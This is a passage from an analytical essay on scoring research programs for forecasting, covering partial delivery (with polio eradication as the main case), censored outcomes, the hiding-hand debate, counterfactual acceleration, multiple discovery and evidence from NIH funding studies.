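| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same unfinished program therefore scores 0, 0.90 or 0.99. The right score depends on the program's goal, so more detail about what the program did won't settle it. A forecaster should choose the curve before checking how far each program got. Otherwise it is too easy to decide that a favorite program's goal was proportional after seeing its results.

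Many goals, such as eradicating a disease, yield part of their benefit as the work proceeds and the rest only on completion. If a share *w* of the benefit builds up in proportion to the work, an unfinished program that has done a fraction *x* of the work scores *wx*. With *w* at one half, a program that is 90% complete scores 0.45. One that is 99.9% complete scores just under 0.50, and finishing the last 0.1% raises its score to 1.

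### Smallpox and polio

In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977, about ten months after the deadline. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and countries could then stop vaccinating against it. A judge who applied the deadline strictly would have to score this major public health achievement as a failure.

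The polio program had the same kind of goal but a very different history. *Global eradication of poliomyelitis by the year 2000* (1988), a resolution WHO's member states passed at the World Health Assembly, committed the organisation to that goal and date. There were then an estimated 350,000 cases a year in more than 125 countries. About a decade later, Mastny's *Polio is nearing eradication* reported that recorded cases had fallen by 90%, from more than 35,000 to just over 3,200, though the true numbers were probably ten times higher.

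The program was then 90% complete by the most natural measure. More than 25 years later, it is still running. The Independent lists missed deadlines in 2000, 2004, 2009, 2012 and 2016. WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023) gives the target as the end of 2023. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the program, now aims in its extended strategy to certify the eradication of the wild virus by the end of 2027 (GPEI, 2024). It allows until the end of 2029 for a form of polio that comes from the oral vaccine, whose weakened virus can regain the ability to paralyse as it spreads among unvaccinated people.

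Afghanistan had 42 cases of wild polio in 2026 by late October, up from 21 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan health officials blamed the return of many refugees from Pakistan, the only other country where the wild virus is still endemic. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) put the world total at 48 at about the same time. Pakistan's count reached ten a month later, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). Certification of eradication by the end of 2027 now looks very unlikely, because the certifiers first wait for a long period with no trace of the virus.

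Yet the program has done enormous good. GPEI's *Donors & Financing* credits it with a 99.9% drop in cases and with sparing more than 20 million people from paralysis, some of whom would have died. Donors have given over $21 billion through WHO and UNICEF, or about $1,000 for each person spared. These numbers come from a fundraising page, and the spending total leaves out much of what the affected countries spent. Even if the true benefit were half as large, few research or health programs could match it.

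A child who escaped polio in 1995 keeps that benefit whatever happens next, so the proportional part of the benefit is permanent. The threshold part, the freedom to stop vaccinating, has not been achieved. GPEI's partners still vaccinate 370 million children a year, and the virus can spread again wherever they miss too many. Polio should therefore count as a failure when a forecaster estimates how often programs eradicate a disease on time, but as a very large success when a funder asks whether the money did any good.

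### Ways of recording partial delivery

The polio program's record in 2026 looks like this under four common methods.

| Method | Polio in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail |
| Ordered grades (none, some, most, all) | Most |
| Fraction of milestones, counting countries freed of endemic wild virus | At least 98% |
| Value delivered | More than 20 million people spared paralysis, but no end to vaccination |

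A pass-or-fail score is the easiest to turn into a base rate and suits threshold goals well. But it gives the polio eradication program the same failing score as a program that spent its money and prevented nothing.

Ordered grades keep more of the record without implying false precision. But they are only ranks, and averaging them assumes that the step from "none" to "some" is worth as much as the step from "most" to "all", which nobody has shown. The World Bank's split rating relies on this assumption when it averages scores from 1 to 6. It is safer to report the share of programs that reached each grade or better, for example that 20% reached the whole goal and 50% reached at least most of it.

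Measuring the value a program delivered comes closest to what a funder wants to know. It also takes the most work, and the estimates often come from the program itself. Comparing programs with unlike benefits, such as a vaccine and a telescope, requires judgments on which reasonable people will differ widely.

Scoring a program by the fraction of milestones completed can be badly misleading when the hardest step comes last, even though counting milestones seems objective. Suppose a program has ten milestones in a fixed order. Each of the first nine has a 95% chance of success once the team reaches it, and the tenth has a 20% chance. The program starts with a 0.95⁹ × 0.20, or about 13%, chance of finishing. After nine milestones it scores 90%, but its chance of finishing has risen only to 20%.

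If the hard step comes first instead, a team that gets past it has met one milestone out of ten, but its chance of finishing is 0.95⁹, or 63%. That is three times the chance of the program that is "90% complete" with the hard step still ahead.

A forecaster can correct for this by weighting each milestone by its difficulty. One measure of difficulty is the logarithm of the milestone's chance of success, which lets difficulties add where chances multiply. The nine easy milestones then make up 22% of the total difficulty. Even rough weights are better than treating all ten milestones as equally difficult, but they are only as good as the estimated chances of success, which someone has to produce before the results are known.

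Hard steps often come last. Program managers can show funders early progress by starting with the easy work. A campaign against a disease also clears it first from places where vaccinators can work freely, so the remaining cases are in places where war, poverty or distrust keeps vaccinators out. The Independent wrote that the final 1% of polio has proved "remarkably resistant".

### Late and unfinished programs

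The polio program failed to eradicate the disease by 2000, but it is still unknown whether it will ever do so. For the goal without a deadline, the program's outcome is censored, meaning not yet observed, so it should not yet be counted as a failure.

The simplest way to handle lateness is to record dates instead of verdicts. For each program, the forecaster notes the year it reached its goal or, failing that, the last year anyone checked. The forecaster can then use the same record for any deadline.

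This example uses ten invented programs, with years counted from each program's start. Three succeeded, in years 8, 12 and 20. Three were still running when last observed, two in year 10 and one in year 15. The other four reached year 25 without success. Observers followed all ten for at least ten years, so the ten-year success rate is one in ten.

The rate by year 25 is harder to work out. Counting the three programs still running as failures gives 3 out of 10, or 30%, which is too low if any of them succeeds by then. Dropping them gives 3 out of 7, or 43%, which is usually too high because it discards 35 years of work without a success while keeping every success.

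The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, includes each program for as long as it was observed. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. At the date of each success, the forecaster counts the programs still under observation that had not succeeded before that date, and calculates the share that did not succeed on it. Multiplying these shares up to any date gives the estimated chance that a program has not succeeded by then.

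| Year of success | Programs still being observed | Share without success that year | Chance of no success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.62 |

Seven programs remain at year 12 because one has succeeded and observation of two others ended in year 10. By year 20, five remain because another has succeeded and one was last observed in year 15. The chance that a program has not succeeded by year 25 is 0.62, so the estimated success rate is about 38%.

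The method can be understood as filling in the missing outcomes. It gives each program still running the later success rate of the programs that had lasted as long. The two last seen in year 10 each get a 31% chance of success by year 25, and the one last seen in year 15 gets 20%. Adding these chances to the three actual successes gives 3.83 out of 10. With so few programs the estimate is rough, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 18 percentage points. The differences between 30%, 38% and 43% are well within that.

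The method assumes that programs whose records end early have the same prospects as those still under observation. This is reasonable when some records are shorter only because those programs started later. It is wrong for abandoned programs, because funders tend to close the programs that are doing worst. A closed program has no further chance of success, so treating it as censored overstates the success rate. If funders had closed the three unfinished programs in years 10, 10 and 15, the correct rate by year 25 would be 30%.

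It is less clear how to score programs that close for outside reasons. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) reported that GPEI would lose 30% of its budget in 2026, largely because the United States and other rich countries were cutting foreign aid. Suppose such a cut ended a program that was going well. A forecaster estimating how often programs succeed when their funding lasts could treat the program as censored. To estimate how often programs succeed in practice, the forecaster should count it as a failure, since a new program may lose its funding too.

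The opposite mistake is to read too much into a program still being open. Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, cites an estimate that organisations abandon only 9% of IT projects, even though these are among the easiest to abandon and among the worst performers. The cancellation rate in Standish's data is about twice as high, but either figure suggests that many weak projects continue. Some research programs also stay open in name after the work has stopped, so a forecaster needs a rule for them, such as counting a program as abandoned after two years without staff or spending.

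### Hirschman's hiding hand

Some programs run into trouble and end up with something better than they planned. The economist Albert Hirschman thought this was common. In a 1967 book based on 11 projects financed by the World Bank, he argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. Because they don't see the difficulties, they start projects they would otherwise have avoided, and once committed they find solutions nobody planned. Hirschman called this the hiding hand.

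Hirschman's best-known example was a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which relied on nearby bamboo forests. Soon after the mill opened, 85% of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from other regions, used timber and began research on faster-growing species. By his account, the crisis left the mill with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

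If the hiding hand were typical, forecasters could worry much less about programs that run into trouble. In 2016, Flyvbjerg tested whether it is, using data on 2,062 infrastructure projects completed in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. He reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. Costs averaged 39% above forecast in the 1,603 projects with cost data. Benefits, measured mainly by use in the first year, averaged about 10% below forecast in the 786 projects with benefit data. A result this far from Hirschman's prediction would occur by chance less than once in 10,000.

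Only about a fifth of projects exceeded their benefit forecasts by more than they exceeded their cost forecasts. Denmark's Great Belt bridge was one of them, with costs 45% over forecast and benefits 90% over. In the other four-fifths, Flyvbjerg saw the hiding hand's harmful counterpart, which *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) describes as optimism that hides problems nobody goes on to solve.

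Flyvbjerg also drew on Hirschman's notes and letters, which show that Hirschman deliberately looked for unexpected successes and did not tell his readers. Anyone who collects stories of lucky discoveries in science also risks overrepresenting successes, because people tell few stories about programs that ran into trouble and found nothing.

Only 327 of the projects had data on both costs and benefits, so the one-in-five figure must be based on those, not all 2,062. The results for these 327 were similar to those for the full set, with costs 53% over forecast and benefits 11% under. A more serious problem is that the test, like the Oxford figures on promised benefits, compares results with forecasts, so it can't show whether a project was worth its cost.

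Several scholars replied to Flyvbjerg in 2018. Ika's *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* accused him of attacking a straw man by leaving out the project difficulties and problem-solving abilities at the centre of Hirschman's argument. Ika also presented a survey of 161 World Bank projects in which the hiding hand was more common than its harmful counterpart. Room's *The Hiding Hand* defended much of Hirschman's approach and stressed projects' wider effects on a country's development. Philipp Lepenies denied that the hiding hand was a testable theory.

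Flyvbjerg's answer to the survey, in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), is largely convincing. By his account, Ika asked project supervisors to recall a project they knew and rate its performance from 1 to 7. People tend to remember their projects kindly. Ika also counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would have produced 57% successes. Even taken at face value, the survey gives little support to Hirschman's claim that the hiding hand is typical. It found the harmful pattern in 3% of projects and the hiding hand about four times as often, or roughly 12%, which is below Flyvbjerg's own figure of 20%. Ika himself regards the paper mill as "a disastrous development failure".

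Room's point about wider effects is harder to dismiss, because first-year traffic doesn't measure what the builders learned or what other people later did with the results. Flyvbjerg replied with a review of transport projects by Roger Vickerman, who found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10% to 20% and seldom make a poor project worthwhile. The review is good evidence about roads and railways but weak evidence about research, where a method or dataset can spread to fields its inventors never considered, and nobody in this debate measured how often that happens.

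### When by-products count

Before giving a program credit for a by-product, a forecaster should check that the result was unplanned. GPEI's *Closing the final gaps* reports that a Rotary International representative at the World Health Assembly in May 2026 praised the polio program for building up disease surveillance, laboratories and rapid response. The Assembly had already asked for better surveillance and stronger laboratories in its 1988 resolution, and said that the campaign should strengthen health services generally. These were therefore secondary aims rather than by-products, and the program can fairly claim to have delivered on them.

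Harmful by-products need the same attention as useful ones. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio are a by-product of the polio campaign, and ending them has become one of its most difficult tasks. What else the money could have produced also matters, since almost any large health program leaves behind some trained staff and laboratories.

By-products that pass these checks should count toward an estimate of what funding a program is worth, but not toward an estimate of its chance of reaching its goal. Suppose a $10 million program has a 10% chance of producing a result worth $60 million, and yields by-products worth $5 million on average whether or not it succeeds. The main result has an expected value of $6 million, which would not justify the cost. The by-products raise the total to $11 million, which makes the program worth funding, but its chance of reaching its goal is still 10%.

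## Would the result have come anyway?

Crediting that program with a result worth $60 million makes sense only if nobody else would have produced it. A forecaster can't observe what would have happened without the program, and so has to estimate its counterfactual impact.

Without the program, the result might never have arrived, or it might have arrived later. If it would have arrived later, the program's contribution is acceleration, which is how much sooner the result came. The same result can add ten times as much to a program's score in one case as in the other.

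### Acceleration

Suppose a program releases a disease-resistant wheat at the start of 2030. The wheat is worth $1 billion a year to farmers until the end of 2059, when the disease evolves to overcome it, so farmers gain $30 billion in all. Without the program, a seed company would have released an equally good wheat at the start of 2033, and farmers would still have gained $27 billion. The program therefore gets credit for $3 billion, the value of the three extra years.

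If a result is worth *v* a year, arrives in year *P* with the program, and would have arrived in year *A* without it, the program's impact is *v*(*A* − *P*).

This formula assumes the two versions are equally good and go out of use on the same date. If the company's wheat would have been worth only $0.8 billion a year, the program also gets credit for $0.2 billion in each of the 27 later years, which raises its total to $8.4 billion. If either wheat would have lasted 30 years from its release, farmers would get $30 billion with or without the program, but three years sooner with it.

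The formula can also understate how much timing matters. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so making one a year sooner can bring all the later ones forward by a year, unless something else is holding them up. Other results lose value if they come too late. A vaccine is worth much less after an epidemic than before it, and a method for aligning AI systems may be of little use if it comes after the systems it was needed for.

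### When nobody knows the alternative date

A forecaster can't know when the seed company would have finished. Using only the most likely date can badly understate the program's impact, because it ignores the chance of a long delay, which would do much more harm than a short one.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company would have been one year behind the program, a 30% chance that it would have been five years behind, and a 10% chance that nobody would have produced such a wheat before 2060. The most likely delay, one year, gives an impact of $1 billion. The expected impact is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 30, or $5.1 billion, and $3 billion of that comes from the 10% chance that nobody would have produced the wheat. Specialists could easily disagree about whether that chance is 5% or 20%. If the probability of the one-year case changes to compensate, the expected impact is about $3.7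 billion at 5% and $8 billion at 20%.

If there is no obvious rival, a forecaster can instead estimate the chance *h* that somebody else would reach the result in any given year. If *h* stays constant, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For a result that stays useful for 30 years, the expected number of years gained is (1 − (1 − *h*)³⁰)/*h*.

| Yearly chance that someone else succeeds | Chance that nobody has after 5 years | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Expected years gained, out of 30 |
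|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 22.7 |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 20.0 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 3% | Almost 0 | 2.0 |

The chance that a rival would have succeeded can greatly change a base rate. Four of the foundation's twenty programs solved their problem, a base rate of 20%. If the foundation counts only programs that were at least five years ahead of anyone else as successes, the expected rate is 18% when the yearly chance of a rival's success was 2%, 12% when it was 10%, and below 1% when it was 50%.

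### Lists of multiple discoveries

Many scholars think that if one person hadn't made a discovery, someone else would usually have made it soon after, because two people have so often made the same discovery at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office.

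In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, which historians now call multiples, in the paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They thought further research could make the list considerably longer, according to the online magazine Heleo.

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) recounts that by 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples of multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Merton argued that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that singletons, discoveries with only one discoverer, are the exceptions that need explaining. He thought many singletons would have been multiples if the first discoverer had not published. A scientist who learns that somebody else has solved a problem usually drops it, and may leave no record of having been close. Merton also observed that people had repeatedly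 noticed multiple discovery since the early nineteenth century, which made the idea itself a multiple.

*The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, makes a similar claim about technology. It cites surveys of hundreds of significant inventions, which found that two or more teams independently came up with almost all of them at nearly the same time.

A list of examples can't show how common multiples are. Ogburn and Thomas did not check what share of a full set of discoveries had a second discoverer, so their 148 cases could be a large share of all discoveries or a tiny one. It is hard to see what evidence could count against Merton's theory if every singleton may be a multiple that somebody cut short. But scientists do drop problems that others have solved, so any count of completed duplicates will miss some rivals who would have succeeded.

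### Measured rates of duplication

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviewed studies that try to estimate how often researchers independently make the same discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists by Warren Hagstrom, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Because a career includes many projects, this supports Merton less than it seems to. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

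Hill and Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. These researchers deposit their finished models in a shared data bank, which usually keeps them confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when teams had independently worked on the same protein or closely related ones. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

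Other methods give very different figures. Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms in evolutionary medicine and found that 5.6% first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is probably too high, because the same author may have used a new term in two papers.

Michaël Bikard looked for "paper twins", pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same parentheses. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. Many twins had appeared back to back in the same journal issue, which is one way for editors to acknowledge a joint discovery. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of papers gives a rate of about 0.03%, but that is too low because Bikard's method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text is available for at least three papers that cite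 both. Clancy could not tell how many papers in the database meet these conditions.

The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first, so its patent office had to rule on competing claims. It issued 1,329 such rulings between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from the same era, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

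Clancy considers 2% to 3% a fairly high estimate of the yearly chance that someone else would produce a typical paper's result. Even at that rate, the table above shows a better than even chance that nobody else would produce it within twenty years. But this calculation treats all papers alike, and important problems attract more researchers. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others.

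Ambitious programs mostly pursue obviously important goals, so the duplication rate for a typical paper is too low for them. Clancy uses 10% a year as an illustrative rate for important work, but nobody has measured it. He expects the least duplication for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. A program's unplanned by-products may therefore have more counterfactual impact than the result it promised.

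Potter's count is the best available evidence on major inventions. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for other people who had worked on each one. In 105 cases (55%), someone else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked or made a serious attempt to build one. In 72 cases (38%), someone else had succeeded or come close. The rates varied little between fields such as chemistry, medicine and electricity.

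The 38% figure is more useful to a forecaster than the 55%, because an early description may be far from a working device. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on something like a transistor in 1926, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time. Bell Labs applied for its own patent in 1948. Even the 55% is far below Lemley's "almost all". Potter also found it hard to tell which efforts were independent, and he generally trusted historians who said they were.

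A count of multiples still does not show how long the world would have waited for the second inventor. Potter has also estimated how long inventions took to appear once they were feasible, in work quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. Of 60 inventions made after 1900, 75% appeared within ten years of the date when somebody could fairly easily have made them. If the chance of invention was the same every year, it was about 13% a year, and losing the first inventor would have delayed the average invention by at least seven years. The true delay is probably longer, because the list ends in 1970 and omits anything that was feasible by then but not yet invented.

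### Discoveries nobody else was near

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has looked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He argued that a scientist who hopes to make a large difference should study these, while lists of multiples suit people who want to know which parts of history were bound to happen. He could find no list of such discoveries, so he asked other people for examples.

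Special relativity looks like a weak example of a result that would not have come without its discoverer. Albert Einstein himself later said that it had been ripe for discovery in 1905, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. Better examples are general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, and vulcanized rubber, which Charles Goodyear developed over years of largely solitary work.

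Gregor Mendel deserves credit for being the first to find the laws of inheritance, but he accelerated genetics very little. He published the laws in 1866, and hardly anyone took notice until 1900, when several botanists reported the same patterns. Those botanists had largely found the laws for themselves, so genetics would probably have started at about the same time if Mendel had never bred his peas.

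This objection applies well beyond Mendel. The clearest evidence that a discovery was ahead of its time is a long period in which nobody repeated it. But scientists who knew about the discovery had no reason to repeat it, and a discovery they ignored, like Mendel's, did little good during that period. The discoveries that are easiest to identify as singletons are therefore often the ones that made the least difference.

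One way around the problem is to find two groups of scientists who could not easily read each other's work. Clancy describes two such cases. In one, during the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85% from its earlier level. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects grew less similar each year until the war ended. If most discoveries had been inevitable, the two sides should have kept working on much the same things.

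The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades. Borjas and Doran describe fields of mathematics that flourished in the Soviet Union around Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold, while Americans did much less in them than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked every American who might know the answer. When he could finally consult a Soviet mathematician, he learned that people there had done a lot of work on such problems.

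These cases are good evidence that a discovery can go unmade for decades even when capable people are available. They are weaker evidence about the most important discoveries. When Soviet mathematics reached the United States in the 1990s, the total number of papers and citations hardly changed. Americans may already have learned of the best Soviet ideas or found them independently.

### Comparing funded and unfunded research

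Another approach is to compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this with applicants to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. The two groups were nearly equal in quality, so the rejected applicants' output shows roughly what the winners would have done without the grant. Jacob and Lefgren estimated in 2011 that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. The effect was small partly because many of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

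Studies in other countries also found small effects or none. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that winners in the United Kingdom published no more papers and received no more citations than similar unsuccessful applicants, although they later raised considerably more research money. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no gain in papers or citations among Russian winners. Combining the Russian data with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small effect, but the study's author attributed it to the normal career growth of scientists who were already publishing a lot.

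All these studies follow the applicants, so they miss what other people did with the results. They also mostly count papers and citations, and a grant could lead a scientist to do more valuable work without changing either number much.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured effects on other people by counting patents held by private companies. It divided NIH-funded research into areas, each combining a disease with a scientific approach, such as cancer and cell signalling. NIH reviewers rank applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order until its money runs out. Near the cutoff, winning is largely luck. If an area has ten applications near the cutoff, about five should win, so an area where seven win has a windfall of two grants.

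Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate how extra NIH money affects later patents. To check whether the money merely replaced research that companies would have paid for themselves, they counted all private patents related to an area, including those that cited no NIH-funded work. If public money had only replaced private money, this total would not have risen. They estimated that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents.

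That is better evidence of counterfactual impact than a count of papers, but it is not very precise. The standard error is 1.4, so the plausible range runs from about zero to 5.4. A comparison that used all the differences in funding, not just the windfalls, gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, but it does less to rule out the possibility that NIH gave more money to areas that were about to take off anyway. The estimate also depends heavily on how credit for a patent is divided. The researchers split it equally among the research areas behind the patent. In a similar comparison, giving every area full credit raised the estimate from 3.2 patents to 446, which the researchers thought was unlikely to reflect the true effect.

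At least half of the extra patents were mainly for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. An evaluator who looked only at the stated goal would have missed them. But few of the patents led to treatments. Each extra $125 million produced about one patent on a drug that had reached late-stage trials or the market.

Some of the extra patents might also have come later anyway. The patent data end in 2012, so a patent that would otherwise have come in 2015 looks the same as one that would never have existed.

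### Tracing drugs back to grants

In 2025 Azoulay, Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked what would have happened if NIH had been 40% smaller. They used reviewers' scores to identify the grants from 1980 to 2007 that such a budget would probably have eliminated. They then looked for links between these "at-risk" grants and the patents on 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. All were small-molecule drugs, which patients often take as pills. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) give these figures.

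| Link to at-risk grants | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges an at-risk grant directly | 14 | 2.5% |
| At-risk research makes up at least 25% of a patent's citations | 65 | 11.7% |
| A patent cites at least one piece of at-risk research | 286 | 51.4% |

The study traces links between grants and drugs but does not observe a world without the grants, so the last row does not show what share of the drugs would be missing under the smaller budget. A patent may cite a paper for many reasons, and the researchers warn that a citation does not prove that the drug depended on the paper. Some of the scientists would also have found other funding, as the unsuccessful applicants did in Jacob and Lefgren's study, or another laboratory might have made the same discovery.

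The 25% threshold removes some incidental citations but has the same problem. The Good Science Project concludes from it that about 12% of drugs seem to depend substantially on at-risk grants. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a single citation can refer to the discovery that made a drug possible and a third of the citations can be background.

The study also misses some real effects. It leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and medical devices, and it can't trace drugs that came from a second study inspired by NIH research. A smaller NIH would also have trained fewer scientists. Because the errors run in both directions, a forecaster can't treat any of the three percentages as an upper or lower limit on the number of lost drugs.

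### From one grant to a whole program

One grant near the funding line can make almost no difference even when NIH as a whole makes a large one, so Jacob and Lefgren's result does not show that NIH achieves little overall.

Suppose a program funds twenty laboratories, and a charity has enough money to fund one. If a single laboratory loses its grant, the charity funds it and the research continues, so a study of that grant would find no effect. If the whole program closes, the charity can still fund only one laboratory, and the other nineteen stop work.

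Jacob and Lefgren's comparison shows how much a grant changes the winner's output relative to a rejected applicant's. Even for a single grant, this can be much less than the amount the grant adds to science as a whole, because when a rejected applicant finds money elsewhere, that money may otherwise have gone to somebody else.

Grants near the cutoff may also be less valuable than the average grant. Azoulay and colleagues found that an application's exact rank close to the cutoff did not predict its later papers or patents. But an earlier study by Li and Agha, which they cite, found that better scores were associated with better results across all funded grants. If a few outstanding grants produce most of a program's benefit, a comparison at the cutoff will miss most of that benefit.

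None of this proves that whole programs have large effects, and a very large program might displace more private research than a small one. Direct evidence is scarce because few countries have started or stopped such a large program in a way that allows a good comparison.

American research during the Second World War is one of the better cases. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency, paid universities and companies to work on military technologies such as radar. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, used data on all the inventions it funded and found that the spending set off the growth of technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech businesses and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The spending also permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies that the agency had funded.

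The effect lasted twenty-five years or more, much longer than a study of individual grants could detect. The shift in direction matters too, because if the same inventions would have appeared anyway, a few years of government spending should not have changed the course of later work so much. This is probably the best evidence here that a large program can do more than speed up results that would have come without it.

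It still does not show what would have happened to any particular invention. Without the agency, the army and navy would surely have paid for some of the same research. Some of the growth in a successful cluster may also have come from engineers and companies that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, so the national gain could be smaller than the local gains. The program also had an enormous budget and a customer with urgent wartime needs, so its results may not carry over to a peacetime research institute.

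### Rivals that a program creates or deters

Forecasters often judge what would have happened without a program by looking at its competitors. If another team finished six months later, the program sped up the result by six months only if that team would have made the same progress had the program not existed.

The two inventions of vulcanized rubber may not have been independent, though they look like a multiple. Thomas Hancock developed his own process in England at about the same time as Goodyear, but according to Potter, he apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Hancock might not have developed his process without Goodyear, so the short gap between them is almost no evidence of how much later vulcanized rubber would otherwise have been invented.

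A research program can create its own rivals. Its early results may show that a problem is solvable, and its former staff may start companies. Sometimes another government decides it needs its own program just because it sees the first one's large public budget. If such a rival gets the same result at nearly the same time, the short gap may be a sign of the program's influence. An evaluator who measures the program's contribution by that gap will then give it far too little credit.

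The opposite error is also possible. A well-funded program can scare off competitors, as Merton's argument about singletons would predict. Suppose three companies decide not to work on a battery because a national laboratory with a $500 million budget has already started. When the laboratory succeeds ten years later, nobody else is close, so it appears indispensable. But without it, one of the companies might have finished in twelve years, in which case the laboratory's contribution would be to have produced the battery two years sooner.

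The rivals' history can help separate these cases. If a team started before the program was announced and used none of the program's results, staff or money, its work is good evidence of what would have happened anyway. The company in the earlier pancreatic cancer test example met these conditions, so its success shows that the test would have arrived without the institute. For a team that started later, the forecaster should check whether the program is among the reasons the team gave at the time, in grant applications or letters to investors.

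Companies that stayed out are harder to find, but they sometimes leave traces, such as a cancelled project or a rejected proposal that mentions the program. It also helps to ask specialists which groups had the skills and equipment to attempt the problem when the program began. A group that could have made a serious attempt but chose other work is a possible rival, and leaving it out makes the program look more necessary than it was.

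## How should credit be divided among several contributors?

Most large research results combine the work of many groups, often over decades. In the 1960s two US government agencies paid for studies that traced innovations back to the research behind them. The studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much of that research had begun without a practical aim.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

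The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending had led to better weapons. For Project Hindsight, it sent teams of scientists and engineers to examine 20 recent items of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. The teams looked in each item for science or technology that its predecessors had lacked. They asked the designers where each advance came from, then asked the people the designers named, and so on until they reached the originators.

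*Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, defines an "event" as a novel idea together with the scientific and engineering work that tests it. The project's teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. The 9% includes basic research done to solve a specific military problem, so science without a practical mission accounted for even less.

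The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, responded with a study called TRACES, begun in 1967. Its researchers traced five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic materials for computer memory, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. They classified key events by motive, with about 70% counted as "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge.

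| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly improvements on older ones | 5 new civilian innovations |
| Key event | A novel idea and the work that tests it | A step in research or development, sorted by motive |
| Earliest events | About 1945, or 1935 for some science | 1850s |
| End of the trace | Development of the improved system | First introduction of the innovation |
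| Share without a practical mission | Less than 9% | About 70% |

### Why the two studies disagreed

TRACES looked much further back. About 70% of its non-mission events took place at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented research events. If the researchers had ignored those older events, the non-mission share of events would have fallen from 70% to between 41% and 53%, depending on how recent the product-development events were. The time window therefore explains a good part of the disagreement, but it can't explain a figure below 9%.

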